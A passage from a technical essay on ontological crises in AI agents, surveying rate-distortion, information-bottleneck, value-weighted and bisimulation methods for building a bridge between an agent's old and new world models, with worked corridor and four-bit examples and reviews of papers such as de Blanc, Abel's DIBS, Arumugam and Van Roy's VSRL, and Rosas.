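where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, and the divergence between two tables is the sum of the divergences between their columns. (The formula printed in the paper has ψA₀φ and φA₁ψ in the observation terms. Those products have mismatched dimensions, because A₀ and A₁ produce sensor readings and not states. The version here follows the paper's text.)

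This sum has no size term, so it corresponds to a very large β in the rate-distortion problem. Only the old model's limited number of states forces the bridge to drop detail. The sum also weights every state equally, however rarely it occurs.

### Five cells onto four

De Blanc tried the method on the corridor that turns out to have five cells instead of four. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. A hill-climbing program started from random tables and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and the best result of ten runs was this bridge:

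| | Fine cell 1 | Fine cell 2 | Fine cell 3 | Fine cell 4 | Fine cell 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Coarse cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end cells map to the coarse end cells, and the middle cell splits about evenly between the two inner coarse cells. The split is even because the divergence is infinite when a prediction gives the actual outcome zero probability. Suppose that φ sent the middle cell entirely to coarse cell 2. A step left from there leads to the coarse left end, which ψ translates back to fine cell 1. The agent would actually be in fine cell 2, which has zero probability under this prediction, so the loss would be infinite. Sending the middle cell entirely to coarse cell 3 would likewise make the loss infinite for a step right. With the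 split, each of these two predictions gives the correct cell a probability of about 0.36, for a loss of about 1.5 bits.

This would not improve the result under an ordinary distortion measure, which averages the distortions of the separate assignments. If one assignment has infinite distortion, giving it half the weight still leaves the average infinite. De Blanc's sum mixes the predictions first and then takes the divergence.

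The maps still do not preserve the laws. For the reported tables, the total loss is about 9.9 bits over 18 state-action pairs, almost all of it from transitions. De Blanc notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the end cells and holds fairly well for the inner coarse cells, which return to themselves about 85% of the time, but the middle fine cell does so only 28% of the time.

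The translated utility is 1 for the right-hand cell and 0 for the other four, as it should be. But the bridge keeps far more information than this utility requires. If the five cells are equally likely, the coarse cells have probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.97 bits. The random split of the middle cell accounts for 0.2 bit of that, so the rate is about 1.77 bits. A map that records only whether the agent is at the right end has a rate of 0.72 bit and gives the same translated utility. The remaining 1.05 bits distinguish between cells that all have utility 0 for this agent.

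The smaller map would fail de Blanc's criterion. If the map sends the first four cells to the coarse left end, for example, the old model predicts that an agent in the second cell will see the left wall. The loss is infinite because the agent won't see it.

### Objections to the method

Commenters in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum thread about the paper, asked why it uses this divergence. One worried that its asymmetry might make an agent behave erratically as it changes models. De Blanc partly addresses this by treating each model in turn as the truth and adding the results, so the total is symmetric. But it is odd to treat the old model as the truth when the agent has just concluded that it is wrong. The information bottleneck, described below, gives a better reason for using this divergence.

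Another commenter thought the search for specific algorithms was doomed or at least premature, because choosing and upgrading a model involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc calls the paper's method ad hoc and intends it to open the subject.

Another worry is that the translated utility may rise in jumps. Suppose the four coarse cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new corridor has forty cells, and the bridge sends each block of ten fine cells to one coarse cell. The agent may then gain nothing from nine steps to the right and a full point from the tenth. It seems more natural for the utility to rise gradually.

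The reply is that the bridge can be probabilistic and shift its weight gradually from one coarse cell to the next. De Blanc's bridge does some of this. With the same four utilities, the five fine cells are worth 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. But it split the middle cell because that was necessary to match the predictions, and a corridor with different laws might give a different result. The agent's predictions don't determine whether a utility *should* rise smoothly between two old states, and some goals, such as passing an exam, are supposed to have a jump.

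### Scoring the disagreement between two models

Stuart Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, measures the gap between two models without first choosing a bridge. Each model has a probability distribution over its possible worlds, and a relation r lists which worlds in the old model can correspond to which worlds in the new one. If the models were consistent views of one reality, a single joint distribution over the related pairs would reproduce both distributions. Usually no such joint distribution exists. L(r) is the smallest total change to the two models' distributions that would allow one, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability.

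In the corridor, let r relate the left ends to each other, the right ends to each other, and every inner cell to every inner cell. If all cells are equally likely within each model, each end has a probability of 0.25 in the old model and 0.2 in the new one, while the inner cells have a total probability of 0.5 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one. The smallest repair changes the probability of each end by 0.05 and the total for the inner cells by 0.1, so L(r) is 0.2. Armstrong shows that we can divide this error between the models in any proportion. Assigning all of it to the old model treats the new one as correct.

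Armstrong suggests L(r) as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is in practice. It is low if the models agree or if they disagree only in situations to which both assign low probability. It does not measure how differently the models describe the world when their predictions agree. It also has to be combined with another criterion, because a relation that connects every old world with every new one always has an L(r) of zero. Like de Blanc's sum, it does not depend on how valuable any world is.

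### The information bottleneck

De Blanc and Armstrong both start from a particular way of comparing distributions, whereas Tishby and colleagues motivate the information bottleneck with a problem in rate-distortion theory. The distortion measure determines which features of the signal are kept, and often nobody knows which ones should be. As they write, "an arbitrary choice of the distortion function is in fact an arbitrary feature selection."

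They propose to name a *relevance variable* instead, which is something that the compressed signal must remain informative about. Call it S. For an agent, S might be its future sensor readings. If X is the fine state and Y the coarse state that the bridge assigns to it, the best bridge minimises

I(X;Y) − β I(Y;S).

The first term is the rate, as before. The second rewards each bit of information about S that the coarse state keeps.

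No distortion measure appears in this formula, but one follows from it. Since the bridge sees only the fine state, Y cannot contain any information about S that X lacks. The information lost is I(X;S) − I(Y;S), and a line of algebra shows that it equals the average of

D( p(s|x) ‖ p(s|y) ),

the divergence between what the fine state predicts about S and what the coarse state predicts. Because I(X;S) is fixed, keeping information about S amounts to keeping this average low. So the information bottleneck is a rate-distortion problem in which d(x,y) is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. That answers the forum's question, provided one accepts mutual information as the right measure of relevance.

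There is one complication. The coarse state's prediction p(s|y) is an average over the fine states that the bridge sends to y, so the distortion measure changes with the bridge. The exponential formula for the best bridge survives, because this average is already the prediction with the lowest total divergence from those fine states. A small change in the bridge therefore has no first-order effect through p(s|y). The solution has to satisfy three equations at once:

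- b(y|x) = q(y) × 2^(−β D( p(s|x) ‖ p(s|y) )) / Z(x)
- p(s|y) = Σ p(s|x) b(y|x) p(x) / q(y), summed over the fine states
- q(y) = Σ p(x) b(y|x), summed over the fine states

We can solve these equations iteratively, as in the Blahut-Arimoto procedure, but here the result may depend on the starting guess. Agmon points out in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) that the equations also have suboptimal solutions.

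The user still has to choose the relevance variable S. In Tishby and colleagues' speech example, the best compression of a recording keeps the words if S is the transcript and the voice if S is the speaker's identity. In State Space Compression, the scientist likewise chooses the quantity that the coarse model should predict. So the arbitrary choice has moved from the distortion measure to the relevance variable. This is progress, because naming a variable is usually easier than specifying a distortion for every pair of states. But an agent in an ontological crisis would still need a way to choose the variable.

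### The bottleneck in the four-bit world

Future sensor readings are the natural choice for an agent that values prediction in general. In the four-bit world, three pattern bits don't matter and one value bit does. Suppose the agent's future sensors will show the pattern bits exactly but flip the value bit in 25% of readings. Knowing the pattern bits then gives 3 bits of information about the readings. Knowing the value bit as well adds only 1 − h(0.25), or about 0.19 bit.

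Because the four bits are independent, we can ask separately what each is worth keeping. A pattern bit costs 1 bit of rate and returns 1 bit of prediction, so it is worth keeping once β exceeds 1. The value bit gives a much poorer return. Agmon solves this case exactly. If the sensor flips a fair bit with probability α, the best map keeps nothing of it until β reaches 1/(1 − 2α)², which is 4 for 25% flips. (At best, each bit of rate spent on the value bit buys a quarter of a bit of prediction.) Above the threshold, the map keeps a noisy copy of the value bit that becomes more accurate as β grows:

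| β | Pattern bits kept | Error on the value bit | Rate, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Between 1 and 4 | 3 | 50% | 3 |
| 4.3 | 3 | 25% | 3.19 |
| 5.1 | 3 | 11% | 3.50 |
| 8.6 | 3 | 1% | 3.92 |
| Infinite | 3 | 0% | 4 |

For β between 1 and 4, the best map therefore discards the only detail that affects utility and keeps all the others. When distortion was measured by errors about value instead, β = 3 gave only one error in nine.

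These maps use at least eight coarse states. The old model in this example has only two, good and bad, which makes the result worse. A two-state map can carry at most 1 bit about the sensor readings, and it reaches that limit only if the coarse state is a function of the pattern bits alone. So for every β above 1, the best two-state map splits the eight patterns into two groups of four and ignores the value bit. If we then attach the old utilities to the two groups, the translated utility does not depend on the value bit.

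### Keeping the old model's predictions

This failure depends on something that a bridge need not allow. The information bottleneck is free to decide what its compressed states mean, and its labels are interchangeable. The agent's coarse states already have meanings, because the old model attaches a prediction to each of them. We can hold those predictions fixed. Write p₀(s|y) for what the old model predicts about S in coarse state y, and let the distortion be

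d(x,y) = D( p(s|x) ‖ p₀(s|y) ).

De Blanc's observation term A₀φ uses the old model's predictions in the same way, although it mixes them before taking the divergence.

The average distortion is the sum of two terms. The first is the bottleneck's own loss, the information about S that is lost when the bridge merges fine states. The second is the average divergence between what each coarse state now predicts, given the fine states assigned to it, and the old model's prediction for that state. This second term penalizes breaking the old model's laws, so the average measures both kinds of failure in a single number of bits.

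In the four-bit world, suppose the old model doesn't predict the pattern bits and predicts the value reading correctly in 75% of cases. Every fine state then has 3 bits of distortion from the unpredicted pattern, whichever coarse state it goes to, so this distortion doesn't affect the mapping. Sending a fine state to the wrong coarse state adds another 0.79 bit. At β = 4, the bridge gets the value right in nine cases out of ten, whereas the unconstrained bottleneck at the same β keeps no information about the value.

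There is a reasonable case for measuring loss by prediction. The fine and coarse models share the agent's actions and sensor readings but no states. Until the agent has a bridge between the models, it can compare a fine state with a coarse one only in terms of those actions and readings. This comparison also doesn't require the agent to know what it values.

However, the good result in the example depends on the old model having no states for the patterns. If it had sixteen states, one for each combination of bits, a mistake about a pattern bit would have infinite distortion, while a mistake about the value bit would still have a distortion of 0.79 bits. The result also depends on the sensor readings carrying some information about the value bit. If the reading were wrong half the time, good and bad states would predict the same observations, and the correct bridge would have the same predictive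 distortion as one that swaps them. The same happens whenever two old states differ in utility but not in anything the agent will observe.

### Prediction and control

An agent also needs to know what its actions will change, and correlations are a poor guide to that. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) give an example in which researchers want to summarise mutations at four positions in a mouse gene by their effect on body mass. Wild strains have different mutations from laboratory strains and weigh less for reasons unrelated to those mutations. An ordinary bottleneck with body mass as its relevance variable will preserve mutations that merely indicate the strain.

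Simoes and colleagues replace I(Y;S) with the *causal information gain*, which is how much the uncertainty about S falls when someone *sets* Y instead of observing it. Setting a compressed variable means setting the underlying variables to one of the configurations it stands for, chosen at random. Calculating the gain requires knowing the effects of such interventions, which one can sometimes infer from observations if the confounding factor, here the strain, was recorded.

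In the simulated version of the example, either of two mutations alone has a small effect, both together have a large one, a third reduces their joint effect, and a fourth has no effect. With all the weight on control, the method found the correct grouping into four classes in 95% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck failed to find the correct groupings under confounding.

For an agent building a bridge, this is a better definition of "prediction". De Blanc's method already partly fits it, because it compares the models action by action. But someone still has to choose the target. Simoes and colleagues chose body mass, so the method kept what controls it.

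### When a model learns to predict everything

Experiments in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, show what can happen when nobody chooses a target. DreamerV3, a widely used system, compresses each camera image into an internal state, which it trains partly by reconstructing the whole image. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested how this training affects what the state contains.

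Zhang and colleagues built a small world that shows a geometric shape on a background. The agent's actions change the shape, its size and its colour, while its position is random. The shape covers between about 1% and 21% of the image, and the rewards are random noise, so they contain no information about which details matter. The researchers then trained a separate classifier to identify the shape from DreamerV3's internal state. The classifier was right 99.9% of the time on a plain background, but only 69.4% of the time with random video frames as the background. After the model had imagined 15 further steps without new images, accuracy fell to 29.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

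At least part of the missing capacity had gone to encoding the background. In a variant with 20 possible backgrounds, a classifier identified the one on screen from the internal state 82.4% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The background changed at random at every step, so knowing the current one did not help predict the next.

The agents also performed worse. On a task where a simulated figure learns to walk, DreamerV3's score dropped from 954 on a plain background to 327 with a video playing behind the figure, even though it had three times as many training steps with the video. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) reports a similar drop across six tasks, from a mean score of 777 on plain backgrounds to 397 on random ones.

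One objection is that reconstructing the present image differs from predicting the future. A bottleneck with future readings as its relevance variable would drop a background that changes at random, because such a background carries no information about those readings. Li (2026) provides some evidence for this in *Contrastive World Models*, replacing reconstruction with a measure of how well the internal state, together with the planned actions, identifies features of future images. This worked about as well as an earlier version of Dreamer on plain backgrounds and much better with natural video. But another method Li tried, which predicts a compressed form of future images, did badly as soon as there were moving distractors, so predicting the future is not enough by itself to make a model ignore distractions.

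A video that plays in order is harder to dismiss because its next frame is predictable. It has the same role as the pattern bits. Zhang and colleagues' system, StarWM, selects which parts of the image to encode based on changes that the agent's actions explain and content that stays consistent over time. With a video in the background, it scored 905 on the walking task but only 391 on a task where an arm must reach a fixed target. The agent's actions don't move the target, and the video was at least as consistent, so the system tended to leave the target out of its encoding. When Zhang and colleagues also used the reward to guide the encoding, the score on the reaching task rose to 789.

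They conclude that an agent cannot tell from observations alone whether something predictable but beyond its control matters to its task. In their view, the weight a system gives to predictable content is an assumption its designer has built in, and correcting it requires further information, such as a reward.

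## Measuring loss by value

An agent that can already assign utilities to fine states can measure a bridge by the utility it costs. Let u(a,x) be the utility of taking action a in fine state x, and let a_y be the action the agent takes when it knows only the coarse state y. The *value-weighted distortion* is

d(x,y) = max u(a,x) − u(a_y,x), with the maximum over all actions a.

The loss is the utility of the best action minus the utility of the action the agent chose. It is zero whenever the coarse state leads the agent to choose a best action, whatever details it leaves out.

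This formula applies to the four-bit world only once the agent has a decision to make. Suppose the agent can leave the state alone or flip its value bit, and its utility is the resulting value bit. The right choice always yields 1 and the wrong choice 0, so the distortion is 1 for a mistake about the value bit and 0 otherwise. With the same sensors as before, which misread the value bit 25% of the time, the fine state carries 3.19 bits of information about future readings.

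| What the map keeps | Rate, in bits | Information kept about future readings, in bits | Average utility lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value bit | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| One pattern bit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All three pattern bits | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| All four bits | 4 | 3.19 | 0 |

A one-bit map can preserve all the utility, even though it discards 94% of the fine state's predictive information. The one-bit map that is best for prediction loses as much utility as knowing nothing about the state.

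Weighting by value also makes a bridge most accurate in the states where errors do the most harm. Suppose the first pattern bit determines the stakes, and a wrong choice loses 10 units of utility in half of the states and 1 unit in the other half. At β = 1, the exponential formula gives a bridge that errs in a third of the low-stakes states but in only one in a thousand of the high-stakes ones. Its rate is 0.54 bit, and it loses 0.17 units of utility on average. A bridge with the same rate that spreads its errors evenly across the states loses 0.54 units on average.

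### Grouping states by the cost of confusing them

Horvitz and Klein (1993), in *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization*, applied this idea to decision models in which a program has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world. Most earlier methods of categorisation grouped objects by shared attributes. Horvitz and Klein instead grouped states in which each action has similar utility. For an action a and a category C, they define

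span(a,C) = max u(a,x) − min u(a,x), over the states x in C.

The designer sets a tolerance for the largest span over all actions. Searching every possible grouping is intractable, so Horvitz and Klein's program, TUBA, builds categories by repeated merging. It starts with each state in its own group, joins the two closest groups, and repeats this until one group is left. The designer then cuts the tree of merges at the chosen tolerance. The distance between two states can be the largest span or the Euclidean distance between their lists of utilities. Horvitz and Klein prefer to define the distance between two groups as the distance between their farthest members.

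The main example is a robot that collects rubbish in a university department. It can recharge, wander and record where rubbish is, gather rubbish, or beep for help, and it may be in a hallway, closet, office, stairwell, restroom or classroom. Each of the 24 combinations of action and location has one score for efficiency and one for not disturbing people. With weights of 0.9 on efficiency and 0.1 on not disturbing people, the engineers put classrooms, offices and hallways into one category. After complaints about disrupted classes, they reversed the weights, and TUBA put offices, restrooms and classrooms in one category, stairwells and hallways in another, and closets in a third.

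The categories changed because beeping for help became worth much less in a classroom. Under the first weights, it is worth 0.80 in a hallway and 0.73 in a classroom. Under the second, it is still worth 0.80 in a hallway but only 0.17 in a classroom. The building and the robot's sensors stayed the same, so a measure based on prediction would have given no reason to redraw the categories.

The span is a cautious measure of loss. Under the first weights, a robot that confuses hallways, offices and classrooms loses nothing, because beeping for help is the best action in all three, even though the utility of recharging ranges from 0.24 to 0.63 across them. Under the second weights, two categories would be enough for perfect decisions, because beeping is best in hallways and stairwells, and no action beats recharging anywhere else. The caution is useful when the robot is unsure which category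 it is in, because it then has to average each action's utility across categories, and the result depends on how large the utilities are, not only on which action is best in each category.

### A decision-maker with limited capacity

Horvitz and Klein's designer chooses how much error to accept. In Genewein and Braun (2013), *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, categories appear because the decision-maker can process only so much information. They treat the decision-maker as a channel that takes in a situation x and puts out an action a. The compressed object is the situation, and the best behaviour b(a|x) maximises

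expected utility − (1/β) × I(X;A),

where I(X;A) measures how much the action depends on the situation. Maximising this is the same as minimising rate + β × average utility lost, so the Blahut-Arimoto procedure finds the answer:

b(a|x) = q(a) × 2^(β u(a,x)) / Z(x).

Here q(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. Two situations belong to the same category if the agent behaves the same way in both, so nobody has to define coarse states.

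In their first example, an agent faces two equally likely situations and has four actions:

| Action | Utility in situation 1 | Utility in situation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First specialised action | 1 | 0 |
| Second specialised action | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Useless action | 0 | 0 |

With plenty of capacity, the agent uses 1 bit to tell the situations apart and always earns 1, whereas with none it always takes the compromise and earns 0.7. As β falls, the agent at first keeps to the specialised actions but confuses them increasingly often. It then switches abruptly to the compromise at a β of about 1.8 (Genewein and Braun use natural logarithms; with information measured in bits, the value is about 2.6).

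Just above the switch, the agent picks the right specialised action 86% of the time, at a rate of 0.41 bit. An agent limited to a lower rate should therefore take the compromise some of the time, because always relying on a poor distinction between the situations would yield less value.

The second example has three tasks in which the agent colours cells of a three-by-three grid. In the first, the reward is 1 per coloured cell, but only if a whole row and a whole column stay white, so the nine best patterns have four coloured cells each. In the second, the reward is 4 for any of the 126 patterns with exactly four coloured cells. In the third, the reward is 1 per coloured cell if the number of coloured cells is even, so the best patterns have eight.

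At β = 10, the agent used the same nine patterns for the first two tasks. The other 117 patterns would have given the same utility on the second task, but using them would have needlessly made its behaviour depend on the task. At β = 0.1, it used four-cell patterns for the third task too, which saved information but earned 4 there instead of 8.

The framework penalises the agent for adapting its behaviour to the situation but not for working out q(a), its default behaviour. The algorithm also evaluates the utility of every action in every situation, which may take far more computation than the resulting agent saves.

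### Compressing an expert's behaviour

Utilities are often harder to obtain than examples of good behaviour, so Abel, drawing on joint work with five colleagues, uses an expert's choices instead. The setting is a *Markov decision process*, which has states, actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected total of future rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1.

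The method compresses the states. Its source distribution describes how often the expert visits each state, with early visits counting for more. Ideally, the map would minimise

number of coarse states + β × average value lost relative to the expert.

This is hard to do directly, so Abel minimises a substitute:

H(Y) + β × average of D( π_E(·|x) ‖ π(·|y) ).

Here π_E is the expert's policy, π is a policy that sees only coarse states, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The formula is Strouse and Schwab's deterministic information bottleneck with the expert's action as the relevance variable. The DIBS algorithm assigns fine states to coarse ones by Strouse and Schwab's rule, then sets the policy in each coarse state to the average of the expert's policies in the fine states assigned to it. It repeats both steps until they converge to a local minimum, which may not be the global one.

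Two bounds connect the substitute to the original goal. First, low entropy limits the number of coarse states in regular use. At most 1 + H(Y) / (δ log₂(1/δ)) of them can have a probability above a small threshold δ, where the 1 is needed because a map to a single state has zero entropy. Second, if the average divergence is at most k, the average value lost is at most √(2k) times the largest possible value.

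The second bound does not hold for every distribution over states, although the thesis presents it that way. If the distribution covers only the starting state, two policies can agree there, which makes k zero, and still differ in every later state. For the states the expert visits, a standard argument shows that the value lost from the start is at most the largest possible value times √(k/2)/(1−γ), with k in nats. With the thesis's γ of 0.99, this bound is informative only if k is below 0.0002. So close enough imitation preserves value, but we can't tell from the theory how well DIBS performs at the settings people would use.

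The experiments are more encouraging. Abel tested DIBS on Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid with internal walls, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The expert followed the best route but made a random move 5% of the time. At β = 0, DIBS merged all the states into one and lost about 0.45 in value. With two coarse states, the agent came close to the expert's performance. At β = 1, the loss was almost zero, and a typical map had four coarse states that roughly corresponded to the four directions of movement. At β = 20, the map had many more states, but the policy was no better.

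A coarse map also sped up learning at first. Abel gave the maps to Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. Within 100 episodes, it did best with the map for β = 1. Over 1,000 episodes, Q-learning on the original states overtook every version that used a map, because it could represent policies that the maps had ruled out.

A neural-network version compressed screens of the video game Breakout into 25 numbers. Its score improved with β but stayed below the expert's. Abel trained a second network to reconstruct the screens from those numbers. The reconstructions showed the paddle's position and the shape of the bricks much better at β = 2,048 than at β = 2.

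However, imitation is an imperfect stand-in for utility. If two routes are equally good and the expert always takes one of them, a map that leads the agent to take the other has a high distortion but loses no value. A harmless detour and a fatal step have the same distortion if the expert is equally unlikely to take either. The random moves in Abel's expert also served a technical purpose, because without them a single action that the expert never takes could make the divergence infinite or meaningless, depending on which policy excludes it.

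### Compressing the environment itself

So far, the agent or its designer has known the fine model and compressed its states. A learning agent may not know the model, and it can save effort by not learning the parts that don't matter. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2022), distinguishes work that treats behaviour as a channel with limited capacity, like Genewein and Braun's, from work that uses rate-distortion theory to choose what an agent should learn.

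Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, take the second approach. Their source is the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in, so they compress a whole Markov decision process M into a simpler process M̃, which the agent tries to learn instead.

To measure the distortion, they use *value equivalence*, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. It rests on the *Bellman update*, the basic step of planning. Given a policy π and a function V that assigns a value to every state, the update for model M is

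(B V)(x) = expected reward in x + expected V(next state),

where the agent follows π and M supplies the probabilities. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions V, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. If the sets contain all policies and functions, only the true model qualifies. Smaller sets let in more models.

Suppose the four-bit world changes over time and every function V of interest depends only on the value bit. A model that correctly predicts the rewards and the changes in the value bit is then value equivalent to the true model, even if it mispredicts every pattern bit.

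The distortion between M and M̃ is the largest squared difference between their updates, over all states and all the chosen policies and functions. Arumugam and Van Roy use this distortion measure to modify posterior sampling, an existing method. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one possible environment from its beliefs at the start of each episode, acts optimally for that environment, and updates its beliefs. In their algorithm, Value-equivalent Sampling for Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), the agent first passes the drawn environment through the lowest-rate channel whose average distortion is at most D, then acts optimally for the simplified environment that comes out.

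They prove a bound on *regret*, the total reward the agent can expect to lose compared with an agent that behaved optimally from the start. Over K episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D.

R(D) is the rate-distortion function for the agent's initial beliefs. The proof assumes that the agent's squared regret per unit of information gained is at most Γ.

The first term bounds the loss from learning the simplified environment, and the second bounds the loss from having simplified it. Raising D leaves less to learn but increases the loss allowed in every episode. With ten steps per episode and D = 0.0001, for example, the second term allows a loss of 0.2 per episode, out of a maximum reward of 10. The first term grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so a short-lived agent has more reason to simplify than a long-lived one. A designer who knows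 that the agent can hold only R bits can instead replace R(D) in the bound with R, and D with the lowest distortion that R bits allow.

Arumugam and Van Roy also consider a distortion that compares how good each action is under optimal play and ignores all other policies. For exact equivalence in a finite environment, this distortion improves the bound from growing in proportion to the number of states to growing roughly with the square root of that number.

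Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the purpose of VSRL with an environment made of many smaller ones that run in parallel, where the n-th contributes a reward of at most 1/n. Ordinary posterior sampling keeps exploring to learn all of them, while VSRL can ignore those whose rewards are too small to matter. The result is theoretical, and they leave open how to run the algorithm on high-dimensional problems.

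### Bisimulation distance

A good distortion measure for sequential decisions must account for delayed consequences, because two states may offer the same reward now but lead to different futures. *Bisimulation* does this by extending lumpability, the condition for a grouped Markov chain to remain a Markov chain. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same total probability of leading into each group of bisimilar states. An agent can merge such states without losing value.

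Exact bisimulation is very strict. As *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, two states with identical dynamics fall into different groups if their rewards differ by any amount, however small. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. In a common form, it satisfies

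d(x,x′) = max over actions a of [ |r(x,a) − r(x′,a)| + γ W( P(·|x,a), P(·|x′,a) ) ].

Here r is the reward, and P(·|x,a) gives the probabilities of the next state. W is the *Kantorovich distance*, which measures how much probability has to move between states, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each amount moved is multiplied by the distance d between the two states, and W is the smallest possible sum of these products.

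The definition is circular because W depends on d, but we can solve it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a unique answer. Suppose a good state stays good forever and gives a reward of 1 per step, while a bad state stays bad forever and gives 0. With γ = 0.95, the distance between them must satisfy d = 1 + 0.95d, so it is 20, which is also their difference in value. In general, the optimal values of two states never differ by more than their bisimulation distance, and the distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. If the pattern bits of the four-bit world never influence a reward or a later value bit, the distance between any two states with the same value bit is zero.

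Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses this kind of distance as a distortion measure. Rosas compresses pairs of states and actions, because different actions can play the same role in different states. When a person walks, for instance, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg at one moment and the left leg at the next. The distance between two pairs (x,a) and (x′,a′) is

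|r(x,a) − r(x′,a′)| + γ W( P(·|x,a), P(·|x′,a′) ).

An encoder maps each pair, possibly at random, to a coarse state and a coarse action, and a decoder maps these back to a representative fine pair. With Y for the coarse state and B for the coarse action, the aim is to minimise

I(X;Y) + λ I(X,A;B|Y) + β × average distance between a pair and its representative.

The first term measures information about states and the second measures the additional information in the coarse action, so λ sets their relative weight. A variant of the Blahut-Arimoto procedure alternates between improving the encoder and choosing better representatives.

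Rosas's main theorem concerns an agent that plans with coarse states and then reads off values for the fine ones. It says that

largest error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error is the most that one further round of planning would change any coarse state's value. The abstraction error is the largest expected distance between any fine state and the state we get back after encoding and decoding it. We compute the distance between two states by matching each action in one with the most similar action in the other. The theorem also requires the distortion measure to cover the agent's current value function, meaning that pairs at a small distance must have similar Bellman updates under that function.

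The theorem suggests that the agent should raise β and continue with a finer map once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. At that point, even perfect planning with the current coarse states could only halve the bound. In the experiments, Rosas's rule uses the average distortion instead of the worst case, so the theorem's guarantee applies only under further conditions.

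Rosas tested the method on three small problems: a version of Four Rooms with changing goals; Taxi, in which a driver collects and delivers passengers; and DoorKey, in which an agent needs a key to get through a door. The table gives the share of state-action detail that remained at the first checkpoint where the agent's policy was optimal, and the share needed when all merging has to be exact.

| | Four Rooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
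| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-action pairs | 1,664 | 3,006 | 1,165 |
| Exact merging of states | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact merging of state-action pairs | 95.2% | 33.3% | 20.1% |
| Rosas's method | 31.8% | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| Share of state detail kept | 36.8% | 66.5% | 37.3% |
| Share of action detail kept | 86.4% | 23.9% | 35.7% |

Exact merging of states saved nothing in any of the three problems, which shows how strict ordinary bisimulation is. Rosas's method could save more because a policy can be optimal even if the values behind it are slightly wrong. The last two rows show that in Four Rooms the agent could ignore many differences between states, whereas in Taxi most of the savings came from actions, since picking up and dropping off passengers matters only in a few places.

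These percentages compare effective sizes, meaning 2 to the power of the rate, and the savings look smaller in bits. Naming a pair in Four Rooms takes 10.7 bits, and the compressed version uses about 9.0. The figures for Taxi are 11.6 and 8.9, and for DoorKey 10.2 and 7.3. These problems compress much less than the four-bit world, where one bit out of four is enough.

A fourth experiment tested how compression changes with the number of computers in a network. An agent maintains a ring of two to seven computers and can reboot one at each step. A computer is more likely to fail if its neighbours are down. As the number of computers grew, the agent needed a smaller share of the full detail to get 99% of the return it could get without compression. Its coarse states contained the most information about local patterns, such as how many groups of three neighbouring computers were in each combination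 of up and down. These patterns help determine which computers will fail next. Value-weighted compression therefore kept some predictive detail, since future rewards depended on it.

Rosas computed all the distances from exact knowledge of the rewards and transition probabilities, which is slow. According to *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), computing one Kantorovich distance can take a number of steps proportional to n³ log n for n states, and the agent may need one for every pair of states and every action, in every round. Finding the optimal policy directly is usually much faster. The experiments therefore measure how much detail good decisions require, but they don't offer a faster way to reach them.

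### Values on the fine states

All five constructions take some information about value in the fine model as given:

| Construction | What it compresses | What it needs on the fine states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horvitz and Klein | States of the world | The utility of every action in every state |
| Genewein and Braun | The situation the agent observes | The utility of every action in every situation |
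| Abel | States that an expert visits | The expert's action probabilities in each state |
| Arumugam and Van Roy | The agent's beliefs about its environment | Rewards that the agent can observe as it learns |
| Rosas | State-action pairs | The reward for every pair |

Abel's method needs an expert who already knows how to act well in every fine state it covers, although it seems to need the least because nobody has to write down a utility function. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent starts out not knowing its rewards, but it can discover them because the environment returns a reward after each action.

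An agent in an ontological crisis has utilities only for coarse states. If the agent wants diamonds, Horvitz and Klein's table would need an entry for making a crystal of carbon-14, Abel's expert would need to know whether to make one, and Rosas's formula would need the reward for making one. The agent can't get any of these from its old utility function until it has a bridge, but it wanted to use the distortion measure to help choose that bridge.

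## Who sets the distortion measure, and is weighting by value circular?

Something has to determine what counts as a loss in the fine model. It could be the designer, a body of data, the agent's old utility function, or the standards the agent would endorse on reflection.

### Four candidates

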